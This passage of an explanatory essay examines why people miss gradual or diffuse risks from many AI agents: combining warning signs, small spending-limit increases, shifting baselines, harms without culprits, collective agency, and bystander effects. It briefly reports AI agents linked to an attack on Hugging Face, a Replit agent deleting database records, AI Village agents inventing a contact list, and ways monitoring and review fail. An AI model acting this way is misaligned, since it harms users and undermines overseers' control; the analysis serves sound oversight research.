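Probability theory can separate reasonable calm from bias. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that an accumulation of authority by purchasing agents is hazardous. She then receives a series of signs, each twice as likely to appear if the hazard is real (the figures are invented). With $H$ for the hazard and $n$ for the number of signs, Bayes' rule gives

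$$\frac{P(H \mid n \text{ signs})}{P(\text{not } H \mid n \text{ signs})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times 2^n$$

The auditor starts with odds of 1 to 99, and each sign doubles them. After one sign the odds are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. After seven they are 128 to 99, or about 56%. The table compares her with an observer who judges each sign by itself and then returns to the original 1%.

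| Signs so far | Probability if she combines them | Probability if he judges each alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 24% | 2% |
| 7 | 56% | 2% |

The second observer is right that the first sign leaves a 98% chance that nothing is wrong, but he forgets the sign before the next one arrives. An organisation can make the same mistake even if all its staff reason well, because different people may see different signs. At OpenAI, an internal team and the on-call staff each came across the agents' message board weeks before the company connected its agents to the attack.

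The calculation assumes the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hazard is real, seeing one sign doesn't make another more or less likely. In practice, signs often share a cause. If seven suppliers complain because they all read the same news article, their complaints count as only one sign, and the probability should stay at 2%. If the first complaint doubles the odds and each later one raises them by only 20%, seven complaints bring the probability to about 6%. This matters particularly for AI agents because many firms may use the same model, and a single update could change the behaviour of all their agents at once.

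The auditor should also count the signs that did not appear. Suppose she looked for 20 signs, each with a 60% chance of appearing if the hazard is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. She should expect about 12 in the first case and six in the second. Finding only seven would lower her estimate from 1% to about 0.1%. Anyone who lists seven worrying facts about AI agents without saying how many they looked for could mislead a reader who multiplies the likelihood ratios of those seven together.

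### The case for waiting

Whether to act on a warning sign depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the possible loss, as well as the probability of the hazard. Suppose the auditor could order a review that costs \$50,000 and would certainly prevent a loss of \$1 million if the hazard is real. The review is worth its cost once the probability passes 5%, so she should wait after one or two signs and order it after three. If the possible loss were \$10 million, the threshold would be 0.5%, and she should order the review before seeing any signs.

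Acting on a warning can do harm. Robinson and Higgins cite a study of 1,059 people who came to Israeli emergency rooms during Iraq's missile attacks. Missile explosions had directly injured only 22% of them. 230 had injected themselves with atropine, a nerve gas antidote, though they hadn't been exposed to a chemical weapon, and seven had suffocated in gas masks with closed filters.

False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Robinson and Higgins say that people "quite rationally" conclude from past false alarms that they needn't act, though researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. If people who monitor AI agents raise the alarm at every oddity, operators will learn to ignore them, but if the monitors wait until they are sure, it may be too late to act. A small response, such as asking one person to record every alert, avoids much of this problem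 because nobody has to stop work.

OpenAI would presumably have lost some time and computing power by pausing the test in June, which seems minor compared with a break-in at another company. Continuing it is hard to defend if the staff thought a break-in was even slightly likely. But if they saw many odd alerts a week and nearly all were harmless, treating this one as routine was a more understandable mistake.

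### From sudden disasters to slow change

Little of the research on freezing applies when AI agents gain power slowly. A manager who raises an agent's spending limit every quarter is not in shock, and a six-minute delay makes no difference to a process that takes five years. The manager has plenty of time to check with other people, but if they use similar agents and are happy with the results, checking may only reassure the manager.

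Robinson and Higgins note that people sometimes fail to act because they don't know what to do. This explanation probably carries over better to multi-agent AI. Someone who believes a flood warning can move to higher ground, but a purchasing manager who worries about the combined authority of 500 firms' agents has no comparable step, because withdrawing one agent would hardly change the total.

Normalisation of deviance and the near-miss experiments are closer to the case of AI agents, since both concern people who repeatedly make decisions about a technology that has worked so far. An operator might see an agent exceed its permissions, find no resulting harm, and decide the behaviour is acceptable. However, the shuttle engineers had physical damage to examine after a flight, while the purchasing managers would have only a record of good results.

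*Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to the risk from artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It argues that societies used to small hazards treat them as the worst that can happen, as when people build on a flood plain after engineers have stopped the regular minor floods. The post argues by analogy and offers no data on how people judge AI.

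Living through a large disaster can also make smaller dangers seem less serious. According to Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016), people in Japan considered tsunami waves under 10 metres less risky after the 2011 tsunami, which reached 40 metres. If people judge AI in the same way, a dramatic incident like the attack on Hugging Face might make slow changes look harmless by comparison. It might equally make people more alert to AI agents in general.

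None of these disaster studies tested how people respond to warnings about AI. An experiment could show participants a series of reports about a group of agents, ask them for a probability after each one, and compare their answers with those given by Bayes' rule. If participants kept returning to their first estimate, that would be direct evidence of the error in the table. Surveys of experts' beliefs about AI risk can't reveal this error unless they also record what evidence the experts had seen.

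In the purchasing example, the signs may also be too weak to justify alarm. We would expect falling prices and rising spending limits if the agents were simply good at their job. If each sign were only 10% more likely when the hazard is real, seven of them would raise the probability of a hazard from 1% to just 1.9%, and a manager who expected business as usual would be reasoning correctly. Turning the agents off for a week would be a more informative test. If a failure to buy essential supplies were twenty times as likely when the firms had become dangerously dependent, one such failure would raise the probability from 1% to about 17%.

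## How can many reasonable small steps add up without being noticed?

When an agent's authority grows in small steps, a manager may get no warning sign, because each change is too small to trigger a review.

Suppose a company lets an agent commit \$20,000 a month, and a committee must review any change of 1% or more (these figures are invented). Every week, the agent's manager raises the limit by 0.5%. The first increase is \$100. After $n$ increases, the limit in dollars is

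$$L_n = 20{,}000 \times 1.005^{\,n}$$

After 200 increases, or a little under four years, the limit is about \$54,200, 2.7 times its starting value, and the committee has never discussed it. If the manager had instead raised it by 1% every two weeks, the limit would have ended up almost the same, but the committee would have reviewed it 100 times. Whether the committee reviews an increase depends only on the size of that increase, however much the limit has grown in total.

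The company could fix this by comparing each new limit with the limit at the last review instead of last week's. If it required a review after every 10% of cumulative growth, the 20th increase would trigger the first, and the committee would meet ten times in the 200 weeks. The company would need to store only one extra number per agent, but this check would not add up the limits of agents at other firms.

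In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that most oversight of agents has a similar flaw. People authorise a task, software asks them to approve individual operations, and the harm comes from the operations' combined effect. A record might contain 47 approvals and still not show where they were leading. Huang's main example is a coding agent from the company Replit, which deleted 1,206 executives' records from a user's database on the ninth day of a project. But this is a poor example of harmless steps adding up, because deleting records is drastic in itself and a check at that point might have prevented it. None of the 200 increases stands out in that way. Huang also points to a proposal by the researchers Engin and Hand to track an agent's cumulative authority, which would suit gradual cases better.

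### Why each step can be reasonable

A careful manager could approve each of these increases, because it is usually safer to give an agent slightly more authority and watch the results than to nearly triple its limit overnight. Raising the limit gradually works if problems grow along with it and appear while the manager can still undo the increases. It fails if the harm comes late or begins only above a certain level, or if the company has meanwhile let go of the people who could take over.

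*The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) describes how individually sensible choices together ended passenger train service in Ithaca, New York. Travellers relied on the train in bad weather but used other transport in good conditions, which left the railway with too little revenue to keep the service running. Kahn, an economist, thought that he and other residents would have paid to keep it if someone had asked them beforehand.

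Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a post on a website of historical curiosities, quotes his general claim that if the market turns 100 consumers' small choices into one large outcome, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for it. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching page, adds that markets divide decisions into small ones. Governments can offer voters the large decision, but often don't because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

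Kahn's travellers didn't know what they were collectively deciding. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) showed that knowing may not be enough to prevent a bad outcome. He imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may move up one setting in return for \$10,000, but he can never move back down. It seems foolish to refuse the money when the pain will feel no worse. But if he always accepts, he ends up with \$10 million and in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0.

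The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Wherever he stops, he would rather have some other setting. He can try all the settings once a week before he decides, so he knows where he is heading, but he has no reason to refuse any particular step. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's view that most people are in a similar position. For example, one more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will.

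Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The usual objection is that when he gets there, another step will still bring him \$10,000 and no noticeable pain, and a rational person shouldn't turn down what he prefers overall. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares three approaches to such cases, one of which focuses on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A fixed ceiling on an agent's authority faces the same objection, because once the limit reaches the ceiling, another 0.5% may well be useful and do no visible harm. But a company, unlike the man, can give control of the ceiling to someone who gains nothing from the next increase.

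The 500 purchasing managers resemble both Quinn's man and Kahn's travellers. Each manager repeats a small choice many times, and together the firms produce a market that none of them chose. Unlike Quinn's man, the managers may never suffer from the result, since much of the harm could fall on small suppliers.

Neither argument proves that the final result is bad. Kahn claimed only that people might have rejected it. If someone asked all 500 boards whether they wanted agents to control \$67 million a month, most might say yes, because prices have fallen. Small steps hide a problem only if people would have rejected the combined result.

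Reid and colleagues describe a version of this for society as a whole. Agents gradually replace human judgement, each handover looks reasonable and stays well controlled, and people slowly lose power over the systems they take part in. This process is outside the scope of their study, but they suggest why markets may not correct it: besides facing the competitive pressure in Critch's story, companies barely consider losses such as the dignity of work when they assess risk.

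### How people lose track of slow change

People can't judge the total change if they don't remember where it started. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Pauly's one-page essay proposed this mechanism but did not measure it.

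*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured a similar effect that takes years instead of generations. The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that mentioned the weather. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that week of the year. Because temperatures had since changed more in some places and seasons than in others, they could test whether people who had already lived through unusual temperatures commented on them less. They accounted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

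In cold weather, an unusually cold week led to more posts about the weather. But the effect disappeared when a county had been 3°C colder than the 1980s average for more than five years in a row. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

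People apparently stopped commenting on extreme temperatures even though the temperatures continued to bother them. To test whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

A short calculation shows how a moving standard hides a steady trend. Suppose the temperature $x_t$ rises by $r$ degrees a year, and people's idea of normal is a weighted average of past years, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. The gap between this year's temperature and what they consider normal is then

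$$x_t - \sum_k w_k\, x_{t-k} = r \sum_k k\, w_k$$

The gap between this year's temperature and what people remember as normal equals the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of their memories. This does not depend on the year, so the gap never grows. If the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and the average memory is four years old, each year seems 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after a century, when the total rise is 5°C.

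Ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide a gap of 0.2°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future and found that, despite severe warming, people would have found a given year cooler than expected 26% of the time.

The study measured what people comment on rather than what they believe, and the researchers found only preliminary evidence of a link with belief in climate change. They also note that people may not get used to floods and wildfires so easily. Spending limits differ from the weather because a manager can look up old ones. A limit that rises 0.5% a week is only 2% higher than a month earlier but 30% higher than a year earlier, and a manager who saw the yearly increase would probably question it.

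The way a record is presented can also change what people see in it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed participants either a town's temperatures or a record of whether its lake froze each year. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research, they generated the two data sets with matching correlations, so the trend was equally strong in both. Participants who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more.

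The main experiments had 799 participants. In a follow-up with 398, the yes-or-no data made a gradual shift look sudden. Another experiment, with 247 participants and real lake and temperature data, gave similar results. The study's computer model suggests that people treat gradual change in a continuous series as ordinary variation, but interpret it in yes-or-no data as a change in how often something happens.

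A company could keep a similar record of its agents, such as a monthly yes or no on whether its staff could buy essential supplies without them. A change from yes to no would probably attract more attention than a slowly rising limit. However, participants who saw the lake record perceived a sudden change that had not happened. The experiments measured how large the change seemed, and they don't establish which group judged it more accurately.

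AI agents can lose track of the starting point too. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent's conclusion was fairly reasonable given the file, but the people watching knew there had been no list before the file was created.

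### Detecting a small shift across many agents

A change that is invisible in one agent may be obvious in the average of thousands. Suppose someone records, each week, the share of orders that each of 10,000 agents places without asking a human. Each agent's share varies randomly around its usual level, typically by about one standard deviation, $\sigma$. Then every agent's usual level rises by $0.05\sigma$. If the variation follows a bell curve, each agent will now exceed its old average in about 52% of weeks instead of 50%, a difference too small to see by watching a single agent.

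Averaging helps because random variations partly cancel out. How well they cancel depends on whether they are correlated, meaning that agents tend to be above or below their usual levels at the same time. For $n$ agents with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

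In the first pair of brackets, $n\sigma^2$ is the sum of the agents' variances. The other term adds the covariances between each agent and each of the $n-1$ others. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and its true value.

If the agents vary independently, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or $0.01\sigma$. The shift of $0.05\sigma$ is then five standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about once in 3.5 million tries, so the shift is easy to detect.

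If $\rho$ is 0.01, the standard error rises to about $0.1\sigma$, so the shift is only half a standard error from zero and would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Such a small correlation has this effect because 10,000 agents form nearly 100 million ordered pairs. Together, the pairs' covariances contribute about 100 times as much variance as the agents' own variances do.

| Correlation between pairs | Standard error of the average | Shift, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent agents |
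|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010σ | 5.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014σ | 3.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.033σ | 1.5 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 0.100σ | 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.316σ | 0.2 | 10 |

Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because the standard error never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is $0.1\sigma$ when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.01. The shift would be barely easier to detect with a million agents than with 10,000.

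As with the auditor's warning signs, some correlation is likely, because agents at different firms may share a model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure is a different measure from $\rho$ and doesn't give the correlation between purchasing agents, but it makes complete independence hard to believe.

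An analyst could overcome the problem by collecting data for longer. If the shared variation is independent from week to week, averaging over 16 weeks cuts the standard error to a quarter and puts the shift about two standard errors from zero. Reaching five standard errors would take about 100 weeks, or longer if the shared variation lasted for months, as the effects of a model update might. The analyst could also control for known causes of the variation, for example by comparing agents that received the update with agents that did not.

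The \$67 million that the purchasing agents can commit is the sum of their 500 limits, so anyone who has all the limits can calculate it exactly, without standard errors. Standard errors matter for judging whether the agents' behaviour has changed for good or only fluctuated together for a while.

### Who could add up the figures

Who runs the agents largely determines whether anyone can collect the data. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

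Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs all the agents. It can read every log and limit, so it could calculate the sum or the average, and the obstacle is more often a lack of attention than a lack of access. Reid and colleagues use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster than people can review them. Reviewers come to trust the automated output too much, repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Reid and colleagues base this account on older research into people supervising automation, and they do not measure how quickly it happens to people who review AI agents.

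They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and tracking signs of strain, such as how long a reviewer spends on each request. They also suggest that automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people see only the serious ones. Such rules could make slow accumulation worse. A 0.5% increase in a spending limit is low-risk and reversible, so the rules would approve all 200 increases without involving a person, unless they also kept a running total. They also propose planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. To test whether reviewers notice slow growth, the company would have to plant a series of small increases.

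Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each organisation can see its own agents but not the pattern they form with everyone else's, which Reid and colleagues call a *population-scale monitoring gap*. The rules could require members to share data, and the marketplace operator could monitor all the agents together. Even then, the operator might miss the accumulation that matters, because it would see the orders that purchasing agents place but not the spending limits in each firm's internal records.

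In *open environments*, agents from different organisations meet on the public internet with no central authority. According to Reid and colleagues, no platform sits between the participants, so by default nobody can watch them all, and methods for monitoring them from partial data are at an early stage. Even counting the agents can be difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. If one person can register hundreds of agents, an average over all agents may mostly reflect the behaviour of a few operators.

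Companies that supply the underlying models may be better able to see the combined effect than any of their customers. Kahn noted that a business typically makes larger decisions than its customers, because it has to anticipate the combined effect of many small purchases. A supplier whose model runs the purchasing agents of 300 firms could probably see their activity rise together, if its contracts and privacy rules allowed it to look. But it would also earn more as the agents did more, so it might be reluctant to report the rise as a problem.

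### When someone does collect the data

Most of these difficulties affect people who see only one step, agent or firm at a time. Aggregate statistics can reveal a slow trend that none of them would notice. Twitter users in Moore and colleagues' study lost track of the climate of the 1980s, but weather station records let the researchers measure the change against a fixed standard. In the German petrol market, outside economists found the effect of pricing software in public price data, but only years after the software spread.

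Reid and colleagues cite a similar example involving AI agents, from work by the UK's AI Security Institute on the public servers that give agents access to software tools. The share of servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The rise was fast, but it consisted of many separate decisions by developers, and an outside body could measure it because the servers were public. The figure doesn't show whether the change did any harm.

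Someone who wanted to do the same for purchasing agents would need to start early and have data that firms normally keep private. If they began with the first increases, they would see the total rise from \$10 million to about \$14.6 million in the first year. If they waited until the end of the fifth year, their starting point would be \$67 million.

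## Does a harm without a culprit seem less serious?

People might not worry about the combined spending limits of all 500 firms' agents, even if someone published the total every month, because nobody is trying to make it grow. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a similar argument about climate change in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a newspaper essay he reprinted on his Random House blog. He argued that human brains evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, offend moral feelings, are immediate and arrive quickly, and that global warming has none of these four features, all of which terrorism has.

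Gilbert put intention first, arguing that people constantly think about what others want and plan, so a deliberate act grabs their attention more than an accident does. His main example was that Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000 people. State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University website, used his argument to explain why fewer than half of adults worldwide saw global warming as a threat to themselves and their families.

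The purchasing agents lack the same four features. Nobody is plotting, raising a spending limit disgusts no one, any harm is years away, and each increase is small. If Gilbert is right, people should find the agents even less alarming than climate change, because climate change causes floods and heatwaves.

But his examples can't show how much intention matters by itself. Terrorism differs from global warming in the other three ways too, and influenza is much more familiar than anthrax. Gilbert cited no experiments in the essay, and he wrote that the answers came to him quickly after an editor asked the question.

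Readers raised other objections in letters that the newspaper printed as *We are the villain* (Los Angeles Times, 2006). One pointed out that Europeans, who paid more than twice as much for petrol, were already driving less and buying fuel-efficient cars. The price of petrol might explain that difference between continents, but an evolved feature of all human brains can't. Another reader insisted that global warming did have a villain.

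### Punishing people with and without names

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested whether people punish a wrongdoer more when they know which person it is. A teammate treated each participant unfairly in a game, and participants could then give up some of their own money to reduce the teammate's earnings. They punished identified teammates more than unidentified ones, even though the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. They also reported more anger towards identified teammates, which statistically accounted for the difference in punishment. Small and Loewenstein concluded that people feel any emotion more strongly towards an identified person.

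Later experiments often found the opposite. In *What's in a Name?*, Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019) ran three experiments on sexual harassment with 3,988 participants. Participants who knew the accused person's first name considered that person more moral and less to blame. They were also less likely to think the case involved harassment or to support taking action.

Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, collected the effect sizes from this research. They used Cohen's $f$, which for two groups of equal size is

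$$f = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{2\sigma}$$

Here, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the groups' average punishments and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group. An $f$ of 0.26 means the averages are about half a standard deviation apart.

The last column of the table shows this more intuitively. Suppose we randomly pick one participant who judged an identified offender and one who judged an unidentified offender. The percentage is how often their punishments would differ in the same direction as the group averages, if punishments follow a bell curve. If identification had no effect, it would be 50%.

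| Study | Who judged | Effect of identification | $f$ | Random pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein (2005) | Victims | Harsher | 0.26 | 64% |
| Kogut (2011), second study | Bystanders | More lenient | 0.32 | 67% |
| Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019) | Bystanders | More lenient | 0.12 | 57% |
| Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017) | Bystanders | More lenient | 0.10 | 56% |

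Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results depend on who is judging. Victims think mainly about the harm, so a name gives them someone to be angry at. Bystanders think more about the offender's reasons, so a name makes the offender seem more human. This explanation fits the table, but Blanke and Twardawski developed it from these same studies, so it needs to be tested in new ones.

Researchers designed a study in which 1,000 people would read about a thief who takes a backpack while its owner is locking a bicycle. Some would imagine being the owner and others would be uninvolved, and only some would see the thief's name, age and photograph. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan for a journal-style review before the researchers had collected any data.

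In the purchasing example, the victims are small suppliers who lose their customers, while most regulators, journalists and voters are bystanders. If Blanke and Twardawski are right, the lack of a culprit would make the suppliers less angry but would not make regulators more lenient. Regulators are the ones who could change the rules for all 500 firms.

None of these experiments included a harm without a culprit. A participant who reads about an unidentified thief still knows there is a thief. The studies therefore measured how people respond to an unknown culprit, and people may respond quite differently when there is no culprit at all.

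### Victims without names

A diffuse harm often lacks identifiable victims as well. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person moves people more than a death they know only as a statistic. Researchers call this the *identifiable victim effect*, and it was the starting point for Small and Loewenstein's work on punishment.

In *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), participants gave more to people who lost money if chance had already selected the losers than if the selection was still to come. In both cases, participants knew nothing personal about the losers. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) pointed out in *Sympathy and callousness* that donors often concentrate money on a single victim when spreading it out, or protecting future victims, would help more people.

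The effect now looks much weaker than these early studies suggested. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. According to Blanke and Twardawski, a 2024 reanalysis by Maier and colleagues found moderate evidence that journals had favoured positive results and strong evidence that there is no average effect.

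Blanke and Twardawski also list four recent studies that failed to replicate the effect. One of them, *Giving (in) to help an identified person* by Vu, Molho and colleagues, included two experiments with 3,671 participants. The effect may still occur in particular circumstances, but it is too unreliable to explain why people would neglect harm to hundreds of small suppliers.

### Harm from people and harm from nature

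Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) came closer to testing Gilbert's claim, because some of the harms they studied had no human cause. In four experiments, participants judged the same damage to be worse when people had caused it than when nature had. For example, they were more upset about the same number of birds killed by an oil spill if human activity had caused the spill. The participants' feelings about the event accounted for the difference.

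This supports part of Gilbert's argument, since it suggests that people discount harm when they have no one to be angry with. But firms build, buy and authorise AI agents, so people may see the harm from these agents as man-made even if no single firm is responsible. In that case, based on the experiments, people would take it more seriously than the same damage from a natural disaster.

Siegrist and Sütterlin also found that people judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. A person's general feelings about a technology can therefore affect how serious a particular harm seems. Someone who already distrusts AI might be alarmed by the purchasing agents even without a culprit, while a manager who has saved money with them for five years might not be.

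An experiment could test this by telling every participant that small suppliers had lost the same amount of business. Some would read that one firm's agent had caused the loss on purpose, some that it had done so by accident, and others that 500 agents had each contributed a little. If participants considered the last case as serious as the accident but less serious than the deliberate act, their judgments would depend on intention rather than the number of agents.

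### Blaming the wrong party

People sometimes invent a culprit for a harm that has none. *Intentionality bias* is the tendency to assume that people meant to do what they did, even if it was an accident. *Proportionality bias* is the tendency to assume that big events have big causes.

Leman and Cinnirella (2007) gave 64 people one of four versions of a story about an attempt to assassinate a president. Those who read that the president had died were more likely to believe in a conspiracy than those who read that he had survived. This was a small study of a fictional event. Research by Spina and colleagues (2010) also suggests that the tendency to expect causes to be as large as their effects is stronger in North America than in East Asia.

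These biases work against the one Gilbert described, but perhaps at a different time. Proportionality bias affects how people explain big events. While the agents' limits are rising by 10% a quarter, there is no such event and no culprit, so people may overlook the increases. If the market later breaks down, they will have a big event to explain and may wrongly conclude that someone planned it.

Suppose a small supplier loses hundreds of customers in a week because the model behind most of the purchasing agents rates it poorly. The owner might suspect that a rival bribed the model's developer. A regulator who finds no bribe may close the case, although the market still depends on the agents. If the regulator wrongly fines the developer, the agents' 500 spending limits stay the same.

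A false suspicion could also do some good, since the investigators might have to collect orders from many firms and would then see the total for the first time. This is a reason to distinguish misplaced blame from neglect, as people who blame the wrong party have at least noticed that something is wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence either way, because it had named coordinating agents and a known owner.

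### Can the group itself be the culprit?

Perhaps the 500 agents form a group with a goal of its own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group is a *collective agent* if we can correctly predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members don't have to share this goal.

Suppose a firm's purchasing system consists of two programs. The first predicts how much the firm would save with each supplier, and its developers reward it only for accuracy. The second chooses the supplier with the highest predicted saving, and its developers reward it only for the size of that prediction. If the firm would save \$260 with supplier A and \$660 with supplier B, an accurate first program predicts these amounts and the second chooses B. If B then raises its prices until the firm would save only \$100,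 the first program lowers its prediction and the second switches to A.

Together, the two programs act like one agent with the goal of saving money, though neither has that goal alone. Jørgensen and colleagues proved this for a simple version of the *actor-critic* algorithm, a common machine learning design with the same structure.

They compare a detailed model of the members, $M$, with a simpler model, $M^*$, that treats the group as one agent. The simpler model is valid if

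$$P_{S(M;\,y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{S(M^*;\,\omega(y))}(V^*)$$

Here, $y$ is a change someone makes to the system, such as raising B's prices, and $\omega(y)$ is the same change in the simpler model. $V$ is what happens in the detailed model, $\tau(V)$ is that outcome in the simpler model's terms, and $V^*$ is what happens in the simpler model. $S$ means we look at the stable outcomes after the change, in which each agent's behaviour fits everyone else's. The equation holds if both models give the same probabilities for what happens, and it must hold for every change under consideration. Otherwise, the goal might fit the group's past behaviour only by coincidence.

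The single agent in $M^*$ must also choose the best action for its goal in all circumstances, and its behaviour must change in at least some of them. Without the second condition, a rock would count as an agent whose goal is equally satisfied by anything.

Members who do share a goal may still fail the test. Suppose two purchasing agents each score one point if both choose supplier A, two points if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing A. A single agent that controlled both orders would always choose B, so the simpler model wrongly predicts B. That prediction would be correct if each agent assumed the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then choose B.

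Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much to pollute. They tried to predict how the result would change if the citizens' preferences changed, and compared their predictions with a baseline that assumed no change.

Treating each country as one agent reduced the error from the baseline by 88.6% when the median vote decided, and by 95.0% under a system that used payments to encourage honest voting. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Whether a country behaved like an agent therefore depended on how it combined its citizens' choices, and no citizen had to intend for it to behave like one.

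### What the test means for accumulation

A group can pursue a goal that none of its members has, so the purchasing agents could have a goal as a group even if no single agent intends it. The rise from \$10 million to \$67 million doesn't show whether they do, because the total would rise either if the group were seeking authority or if 500 managers were pleased with their savings.

To tell these apart, we would have to see what happens when conditions change. Suppose higher limits stopped saving the firms money. If the managers then stopped raising them and the total levelled off, the growth was probably a by-product of the search for savings. If the group were seeking authority, we would expect it to find another way to grow, such as by concealing the losses or moving orders to firms that were still raising their limits.

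The group might also be a collective agent with a different goal, such as low prices. The accumulation would then be a side effect of pursuing that goal, much as pollution is a side effect of manufacturing.

Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a group can't be a collective agent in any meaningful sense if its members never change how they make decisions in response to changes elsewhere in the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. Purchasing agents that followed fixed rules would therefore not qualify by themselves, but the managers do respond to results, so the agents and managers together might.

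No one has yet used the test to settle such a question for real AI agents. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss applying it to groups of language models, but their evidence is proofs and a simulation. Their models also describe stable outcomes rather than how a system reaches them, which significantly limits their use for studying accumulation over five years. The test also requires observing many firms' responses to the same change, such as a sudden rise in prices.

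Even a group that passed the test would not necessarily deserve blame. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that pursuing a goal rationally is all there is to agency, and we usually blame only those who could have understood what they were doing. The test result would matter more for choosing a remedy. If the growth is a by-product of savings, a tax or limit that removes the benefit of further growth should stop it. If the group is seeking authority, it may find a way around either, and regulators would need to watch what it does next.

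## Why might nobody act when many agents and operators share responsibility?

Any of the 500 purchasing managers could warn a regulator that the agents' combined spending authority is growing fast. Writing the warning would take one manager some time and might lose them some goodwill, while every firm in the market would benefit, so each manager may hope that someone else will do it. Under *diffusion of responsibility*, each participant feels less duty to act as the number of participants grows. Most of the evidence for it comes from emergencies in which one helper is enough.

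### The seizure experiment

In 1964, a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people saw the attack and none called the police, though later researchers have questioned this account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested that each witness held back because others were watching too, rather than because city dwellers were indifferent, as many commentators had claimed. A witness in a crowd may feel less responsible, expect a smaller share of the blame, or assume that somebody has already called.

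Darley and Latané tested this on New York University students who thought they were discussing personal problems with other students over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and all the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he seemed to have one and begged for help until his microphone cut out after about two minutes. The students could not hear how anyone else reacted. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

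| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the microphone cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
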